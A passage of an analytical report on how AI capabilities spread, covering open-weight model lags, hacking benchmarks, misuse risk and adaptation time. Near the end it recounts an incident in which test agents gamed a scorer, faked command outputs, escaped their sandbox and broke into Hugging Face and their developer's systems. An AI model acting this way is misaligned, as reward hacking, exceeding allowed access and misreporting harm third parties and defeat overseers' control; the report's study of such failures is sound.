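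### Methods and independent rediscovery

Almost anyone can read a published method, but using it takes chips, data and skilled staff. A company that learns a method can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards, which it can't do with stolen parameters. Leading companies now publish much less. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, which described the architecture, data and algorithms, with its 2023 report on GPT-4, which gave almost none of these details. They found that new methods had come to spread mainly through employees who changed jobs.

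A rival can also develop the same capability independently. OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up with closed models. The same analysis found that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

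The richest developers can rediscover each other's methods almost immediately. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, too close together for either company to have copied the other's finished model. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that Google's new model tied with another of Anthropic's. Evidently, a rival with similar resources can soon find a method that its developer has kept secret from the public.

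### Why cheaper training helps both leaders and followers

Pilz and colleagues explain what happens when a better method or a cheaper chip reaches everyone. In their model, a developer's spending buys calculations, and algorithms turn those calculations into performance. They combine both steps into "compute efficiency", the performance a developer gets from a given amount of spending on training compute.

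When compute efficiency rises, the cost of any fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. "Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" calls this the access effect. Every developer can also get higher performance from its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. Because the richest developer also benefits from the performance effect, it usually reaches the next capability first.

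Suppose a capability would cost $5 billion to train today, and three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000. The table shows how long each must wait until it can afford the capability.

| Yearly fall in training cost | $1 billion budget | $10 million budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 10 times | 0.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
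| 45 times | 0.4 years | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |

With faster progress, the middle developer reaches a given capability 1.2 years after the richest developer, instead of 4.2. At that point the richest can still spend a hundred times as much on a new model with the same methods, so the access effect gives more people the old capability without removing the leader's advantage.

Actual training costs have fallen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 with a little over a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the capability index. Part of that gain may have come from distillation, which the example in the table leaves out.

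Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, mostly in ways that favour the leaders. Budgets grow over time, and the largest have grown fastest. If the richest developer increased its compute fivefold in a year while the middle one stood still, the hundredfold difference between them would become 500-fold. Leaders also find many of the new methods and keep them private. In a footnote, they add that if AI could do much of the research, a leader could run more and better automated researchers, whose discoveries would extend its lead. They wrote this in 2023, and METR now describes something close to it at Anthropic.

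Two things can help followers keep up with the leader. First, many tasks have a ceiling beyond which better performance hardly matters. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader can't get far ahead at that task. A dangerous ability may have such a ceiling too. Second, some dangerous abilities may not need a large budget to develop. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model of the same period. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

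### How far behind open-weight models are

The diffusion lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the capability index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, but the difference is too small to establish a trend.

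The May estimate's gap in points and its lag in months are inconsistent at the usual pace of progress. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, 8 points are more than six months of progress. A small change in score can also change the estimated lag a lot. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than three months before that. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it could plausibly have matched either of them, or a much newer model.

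In a later measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the engineer Sebastian Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. According to a summary of his method in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Raschka scores every model on the same version of an index and finds when a closed model first scored as well as each open-weight one. On its release day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it had matched. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Measuring lags only on release days therefore makes open-weight models look more current than they usually are.

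Most of his release-day lags are between two and six months, but the lag depends on the test. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on his index, while *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Zhu's evidence that newer models have seen benchmark questions in training is another reason to distrust the shortest lags.

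Open models that matched a leading model's benchmark score also used to be less useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### Hacking ability and Mythos Preview

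In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability for open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months for those released from January to September 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from the level of a technically skilled beginner to that of an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such simulations. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do.

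Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's cyber index. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, and closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than July's figure, but the two studies use different tests, so the difference doesn't mean the lag had grown.

Mythos Preview is much more capable at cyberattacks than the models in AISI's comparison. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 out of 10 attempts, and an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 out of 10. AISI warned that the lag of 4 to 7 months it had found might not hold for a jump this large.

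If the usual lag had held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos between August and November 2026. None of the published tests above shows such a match. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (July 2026), Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep says that no open-weight model comes close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. The joint government test of Kimi K3 supports his claim. GLM-5.3 is harder to place because Mythos Preview appeared roughly six to seven months before October. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a later Anthropic model on a general index, but general scores predict hacking ability poorly, as Kimi K3's results showed.

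People can get more out of a weaker model, though. Dennison found that the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around a model, which picks out the relevant code and directs the model to likely weak points. An attacker who builds good software like this may not need to wait for an open-weight model as good as Mythos.

### What a doubled pace does to the lag

If the leader's score rises by 15 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by 5 points. If the leader's pace doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to 10 points, but followers also start improving twice as fast four months after the leader does.

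The lag may change. The table starts with a four-month lag and shows the position one year after the leader's pace changes.

| What happens | Leader's gain in the year | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 15 points | 5 points | 4 months |
| Followers speed up, and the lag halves | 30 points | 5 points | 2 months |
| Followers speed up after the usual lag | 30 points | 10 points | 4 months |
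| Only the leader speeds up | 30 points | 20 points | 8 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it reaches a given ability sooner while followers reach it on the same date as before, so people have twice as long to prepare before the ability becomes widely available. If followers speed up too, new abilities reach everyone more often. A 10-point improvement in what anyone can download would take four months instead of eight. Defenders who need six months to deal with each such improvement could keep up before but would now fall behind, even though the lag hadn't changed.

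### Evidence for fast spread and for concentration

In one possible future, the methods that speed up research soon reach many developers, and open-weight models stay a few months behind the leading models. The best evidence for this is the lags above and how closely the leading companies follow each other. SC Media reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing about three months after Mythos appeared. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, rose from 4.5% of companies' tokens on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 to 63% in early July 2026, according to a report that @IT cites. OpenRouter's customers can choose among many models, so its figures probably overstate how willing companies in general are to switch.

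In the other future, a few companies keep the best methods and models to themselves while they speed up. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are evidence that it wants to keep at least some of its methods private. Besides the commercial reason, Sam McCandlish gave a safety one in a statement in ETV Bharat, saying that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. We can't test that motive, because a company would redact valuable trade secrets whether or not it cared about those risks. But the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could use what it removed.

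OpenAI has been more open in one respect, publishing measurements of its pretraining progress in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. But knowing a rival's position is much less useful than knowing its methods, so publishing them isn't strong evidence that the methods will spread.

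The measured lags also leave out models that companies use only internally, such as the unreleased ones that Anthropic's staff already use to help with research. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, another developer that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. Secrecy protects the research behind a model and also prevents outsiders from distilling the model.

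A rival with the same model would still need a great deal of compute to use it as heavily as its developer does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 per researcher. A tenth of its researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies apply something like 10,000 times as much compute to their models as the public does. A university that downloads an equally good model could read the same papers and write the same code, but not on this scale.

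The supply of open-weight models depends on fairly few companies, which could change their policies. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2. @IT reports that developers are waiting longer after announcing a model to publish its parameters, increasingly for commercial reasons. It is hard to earn money by giving away an expensive model, but China supports several of these developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Political pressure to restrict open models has also met resistance in the United States, where 235 companies signed a letter against limits within days of the White House's accusations.

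General abilities could spread within months while the newest models, and the means to do research with them, stay inside a few companies. Something like this was already happening in 2026. The spread is much better measured than the leaders' private advantage, whose size is mostly a guess because the people who can measure it have chosen not to publish it. If that advantage grows, power could become dangerously concentrated even if everyone else's models keep improving.

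### What staged access and security can delay

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the clearest test of staged access, in which selected users get a model before others do. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic offered them $100 million in free credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI likewise reserved the strongest defensive hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 for approved users.

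Restricting access to a model can give defenders a few months. It also blocks ordinary distillation, since people without access have no answers to train on. But the delay lasts only until another developer builds a similar model and releases it more freely. Anthropic expected many companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The US government briefly tried to limit access to the latest versions of Mythos through export controls, but these can't stop a foreign company from building its own model.

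Publishing a fix for a flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how the security company AISLE gave smaller models the code behind flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including an open-weight model that costs $0.11 per million tokens to run. Their task was much easier than Mythos's, because AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code. One of the models also judged a different flawed piece to be safe. But a public fix likewise shows attackers which code to examine. Once Mythos had found a flaw and the fix was public, an attacker with a cheap model could work out how to break into machines whose owners hadn't yet installed the fix.

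Restrictions can also shut out defenders. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead.

Weight security, which protects a model's parameters from theft, matters most before a release and for models that a company never intends to release. A successful thief gets the capability without the usual lag, and the developer can't take the model back. Good security can prevent the theft or make it take months. It can't stop a rival from discovering the same method independently, or an employee from taking knowledge of the method to another company.

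## How cheap and widespread capability raises the risk of misuse

Very few of the people who download a capable model want to hurt anyone, and many of those few would fail. How much harm follows when a dangerous ability spreads depends on several things at once. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly

people who want to cause it × share of them who can obtain the capability × attempts each can afford × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

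Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 1% of them can get a good enough model, each of those can afford two attempts a year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Together they make 20 attempts a year, and one succeeds about every five years. Now suppose models become cheaper and easier to get, so that 10% of the 1,000 have one and each can afford 20 attempts a year. They make 2,000 attempts a year and 20 succeed, although nobody's motives or skills have changed. But if every attempt also needs a material that no supplier will sell them, none will succeed in either case.

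### What price and access change

As training gets cheaper, more developers can build a given capability and each decides whom to serve, so a larger share of people can obtain it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more compute than GPT-3 required. A rule for everyone who can build a model of a given ability therefore has to cover more and more people.

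Safeguards can limit misuse even when a model is on sale to everyone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get an answer from Astra, and two or three to get one from Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a dozen suspicious requests may get a customer banned. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its refusals faces neither obstacle.

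Cheaper AI lowers the cost of an attempt at misuse only in proportion to AI's share of that cost. Suppose a laboratory project costs $50,000 in equipment, materials and wages, plus $500 for AI. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, the project's total cost falls by less than 1%. An attack carried out entirely on computers may cost little besides the AI, so the same fall in price could allow almost ten times as many attempts.

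Cheaper AI could lead more people to act on a motive to cause harm, though it doesn't give them that motive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale. Someone who would never spend two years learning to break into computers might try it if AI made it possible in an evening for $50.

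The damage from a successful attack depends mostly on the target and on how quickly the victims recover. More capable AI might help people make more harmful weapons, but lowering the price of an existing ability doesn't.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology is the usual example of catastrophic misuse, and the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. Neither group received instructions for the tasks.

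Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI making it about 2.6 times as high.

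Other results in the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of participants reached the step with AI than without it. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

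The participants' experiences help explain why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show people what to do with their hands. The models also made frequent mistakes in one of the tasks, which beginners may not recognise. People who used AI more didn't do better in the only task where Hong and colleagues could test this.

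The trial covers only part of one of the factors above, the chance of success. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. An attacker without those advantages would do worse, with or without AI.

Anthropic's view of its newer models sounds more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

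Both of Anthropic's judgements are compatible with the trial. A well-resourced group already has much of what AI can't supply, such as a laboratory and trained staff. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from these models because they can ask precise questions and reject wrong answers. If so, the same advice could help a professional team a lot even if it does little for a beginner. Mythos 5 is also about a year newer than most of the models in the trial. Finally, the threshold concerns the ability to create something new, and a group can save months on work it already understands without gaining that ability.

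The two kinds of evidence also differ in quality. Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who didn't, while Anthropic judged its own product. A company might understate the danger to protect sales or overstate it to be cautious. The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence about what novices can do with 2026 models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with those models.

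AISI reached a more alarming conclusion about novices. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. This differs from the main result in Hong's trial partly because writing a plan requires knowledge, which a text model can supply, while Hong's participants had to carry out the work. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but five people in Hong's trial completed the main sequence without any AI, so success alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

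For now, a fall in the price of AI matters less in biology than who has access and how good the models are. The risk could change quickly if something replaced hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues say their results may not apply to AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

### Attacks on computer networks

Hacking requires no laboratory, and a model can do nearly all the work itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models' cyber capability by how long human experts need for the tasks that models can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

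Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised the figure from 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model, to roughly 40 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours. AISI has little human timing data for those tasks and says it can't yet tell whether the improvement was a single jump or a faster trend. AISI also limits how much text a model may use per task, which makes the scores lower than they could be.

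As models complete longer tasks on their own, attackers need less skill. Someone who has to guide a model every 15 minutes must understand the attack, but if the model can work alone for a day, its user may only need to choose a target. This increases the share of people who can carry out an attack, even if the model costs the same.

Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

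On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models solved the cybersecurity test in every run they completed. The newer model completed 12 runs and the older one 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test.

The test left out much of what protects a real company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI acknowledged that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and that one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh,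 NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

The result is a rare direct measurement of what a dangerous ability costs. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the price fell by a factor of 2.6 from one version to the next. With $10,000, an attacker could pay for 23 runs at the first price and 59 at the second. If each run had a 5% chance of succeeding against a real network, the chance of at least one success would rise from 69% to 95%. This assumes that the attacker can get such a model without its safeguards and tries a different network each time, since repeated attempts on the same one might fail for the same reason or alert its owner.

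Models have also improved at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, according to tests by the security company Irregular. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "hard" challenges rises from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since the older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

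### What criminals and states are doing

Since September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked increase in attacks that use AI agents, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers take free programs that companies use to test their own security and run them against other people's systems. The programs look for machines exposed to the internet and try weak passwords, among other simple methods. Some of the attacks broke into systems or put services out of action.

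The attackers used no new flaws. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that, according to the NCSC, they can now attack faster and more persistently at low cost. Some run cheap open models, while others buy access to AI from illegal resellers. This is close to what the breakdown predicts when only price and access change. More people make more attempts, each using a weakness that somebody could have exploited years ago.

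It is hard to say how large the increase is. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* gives the NCSC's figures for the year to 31 August, which include 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, but that year ended just before the increase. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions down for days, which would be serious but far from catastrophic.

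States already employ skilled hackers, so AI helps them mainly by letting the same staff attack more targets. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, that AI carried out almost entirely. It also relays reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. The August case rests on suspicion, and Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges the United States to spend more on such capabilities. The evidence for ordinary criminal use is stronger because the NCSC has dealt with several incidents itself. AI agents have also broken into systems without being told to, which is a failure of control rather than misuse.

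### Adaptation time

Whether cheaper attacks cause more harm also depends on how everyone else responds. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to trick a company's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that fewer people receive the emails. It can train staff and restrict access to sensitive files, so that fewer of the emails work. It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are worth less.

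Adaptation time is how long society needs to build such defences after a dangerous capability first appears. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". It lasts from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability until that capability is widely available. Toner argues that governments should use this period to prepare rather than try to prevent the capability's spread permanently. She compares permanent prevention to controlling uranium if a bomb needed less of it every year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

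Suppose a new ability takes 24 months to become widely available, and defences against it take 18 months to build, both counted from the day the ability appears. The defences are then ready six months before the ability is widespread. If faster research cuts the time to wide availability to 12 months while defences still take 18, people are exposed for six months, even though the ability is no more dangerous than before.

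AI may also help defenders work faster, but how much it helps depends on the kind of work. In the last two rows of the table, AI makes software work ten times as fast and leaves physical and institutional work unchanged. One defence requires 15 months of software work followed by 3 months of other work, while the other requires 3 months of software work and 15 months of other work.

| Case | Defences ready | Ability widely available | Result |
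|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months to spare |
| Fast spread | Month 18 | Month 12 | 6 months exposed |
| Fast spread, AI helps a mostly software defence | Month 4.5 | Month 12 | 7.5 months to spare |
| Fast spread, AI helps a mostly physical defence | Month 15.3 | Month 12 | 3.3 months exposed |

The measured time for hacking ability to spread is shorter than in any of these cases. Open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in AISI's July comparison, so a defence that took 18 months to complete, starting when the ability appeared, would leave people exposed for 11 to 14 months. Not everyone would be equally at risk throughout, because a half-finished defence would already protect some people.

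To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the open release of a dangerous ability or that researchers forecast it earlier. In the fast-spread case, a reliable forecast six months in advance would remove the exposure if defenders acted on it. But Toner also mentions the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because anyone who had downloaded one of those models would have the ability at once. She is not optimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

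### Why defenders might come out ahead

Defenders can use the same models as attackers and often get access first, as the companies in Project Glasswing did with Mythos Preview. A company can also give a model its full source code and run it openly day and night, while an outside attacker usually has less information and has to avoid being noticed.

A single repair can also defeat a very large number of attacks. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and every customer installs the update, no attack through that flaw can succeed, however many times attackers try. If developers used AI to remove most flaws before releasing a program, cheap AI could leave software safer than it was when only experts could find those flaws.

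Stopping most attacks doesn't require advanced defences. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports the NCSC's finding that most successful attacks still use known flaws, weak passwords and deception. Replacing passwords with passkeys, a more secure way to log in, stops password guessing equally well whether an AI agent or a person is doing it. Haigh says the tools to protect the UK from AI attacks already exist and only the urgency is new.

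Screening works at scale too. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, and AI companies can look for suspicious patterns across millions of conversations. Attackers often have to get past several of these checks in a row. If three independent checks each catch 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% get through all three.

Restricting access also hurts defenders. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder terrorists but also the scientists who fight diseases. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because such weapons need enriched uranium, but a model's parameters are easy to copy, so a similar effort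 against AI might take as much work and achieve less.

This argument is convincing for software that one capable company maintains and updates automatically, such as a web browser or a large online service. It is also fairly strong for government code that officials can inspect directly. In its trial phase, NCSC's Project DROMOS used leading AI models to find hundreds of possible flaws in such code. Someone still has to confirm and fix them, but that work can start before attackers know where to look.

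### Where defence is slow

The argument is much weaker when thousands of organisations each have to act. Suppose 99% of 10,000 organisations close a security hole. An attacker who can afford only 50 attempts on randomly chosen targets has about a 40% chance of finding at least one organisation that is still exposed, while one who can afford to try all 10,000 will find all 100. Cheap attempts therefore shift the harm onto the organisations slowest to defend themselves, and a high average level of security does little to protect them. techUK reports that the NCSC sees poorly protected organisations falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI.

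Some of the slowest organisations are ones that people depend on most. ITPro notes that energy companies run many old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet. A flaw in such a system may have no fix, and replacing the equipment can cost money and interrupt service. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, repair or monitor them. That is sound advice for an office, but a power company may not be able to switch off the system that runs a plant.

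Government programmes are slow as well. NCSC's plan for an automated national defence system, Cyber Shield, runs for five years. At AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double more than twelve times in that period. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and parts of the system may be ready early, but a design based on the attacks of 2026 could be out of date well before the five years are up.

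In biology, even excellent defensive AI would depend on physical work. Toner's examples of preparation include stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect outbreaks, and factories that can quickly make large amounts of vaccine. AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, produce it and give it to patients. Screening DNA orders is faster to introduce because much of it is software, but it misses orders placed with suppliers that don't take part.

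## How faster AI research raises the risk of losing control

Faster research could make a loss of control more likely in four ways, even at a company that never gives outsiders access to its models. Developers may have less time to test each generation, AI may produce more work than people can review, faults may pass from one model to the next, and companies may use powerful models internally before anyone else knows about them. In July 2026 a test at OpenAI went badly wrong, and the reports on it are the best public evidence of how well a leading company notices and corrects such failures.

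### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its task, without internet access. But the agents left messages for one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for their study of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack.

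The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to get the answers without doing the work, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack didn't help them.

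The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected.

Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, but the fakes the investigators saw were tests and were easy to notice. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. The incident was still a temporary loss of control, because hundreds of agents did things their operators had tried to prevent, and nobody stopped them for days. It wasn't an organised attempt to escape human control, and OpenAI ended it by shutting down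 the runs.

Nothing in these accounts shows that fast research caused the intrusion. A slower company could have set up the same test with the same gaps in its safeguards.

### Less time to test each generation

If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimates they now do at Anthropic, a company reaches the next level of capability in half the time. Automated tests can largely keep up, because the company can run more of them at once by using more computers. But other tests take a fixed amount of time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably.

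Suppose a company builds a new generation of AI every 26 weeks and tests it for 12, which leaves 14 weeks for repairs. If the company builds a new generation every 13 weeks instead, it has one week for repairs. Automated checks take four of the 12 weeks of testing, and long trials and the study of odd results take the other eight, so AI that ran the automated checks ten times as fast would save less than four weeks.

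OpenAI's timeline gives an idea of how long it can take to understand a new problem. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw one agent using the message board and others getting online without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after an outage, which happened to erase the board, but agents had a new one by 8 July. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the intrusion came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. A company working at twice its old pace would make as much progress in 68 days as it used to make in 136.

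By contrast, the agents needed less than four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task.

Much of the delay occurred because people saw part of the problem and didn't tell others. A company can fix that without slowing its research. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some of its training after the intrusion, so competition doesn't always force developers to cut testing time. The faster pace of research has been measured, at least at Anthropic, but it is still conjecture that companies will respond by testing less and miss something serious as a result.

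### More work than people can review

AI can write code and run experiments far faster than people can read the results. If an engineer merges eight times as much code, as engineers at Anthropic do, but spends the same time reading it, each line gets an eighth of the attention.

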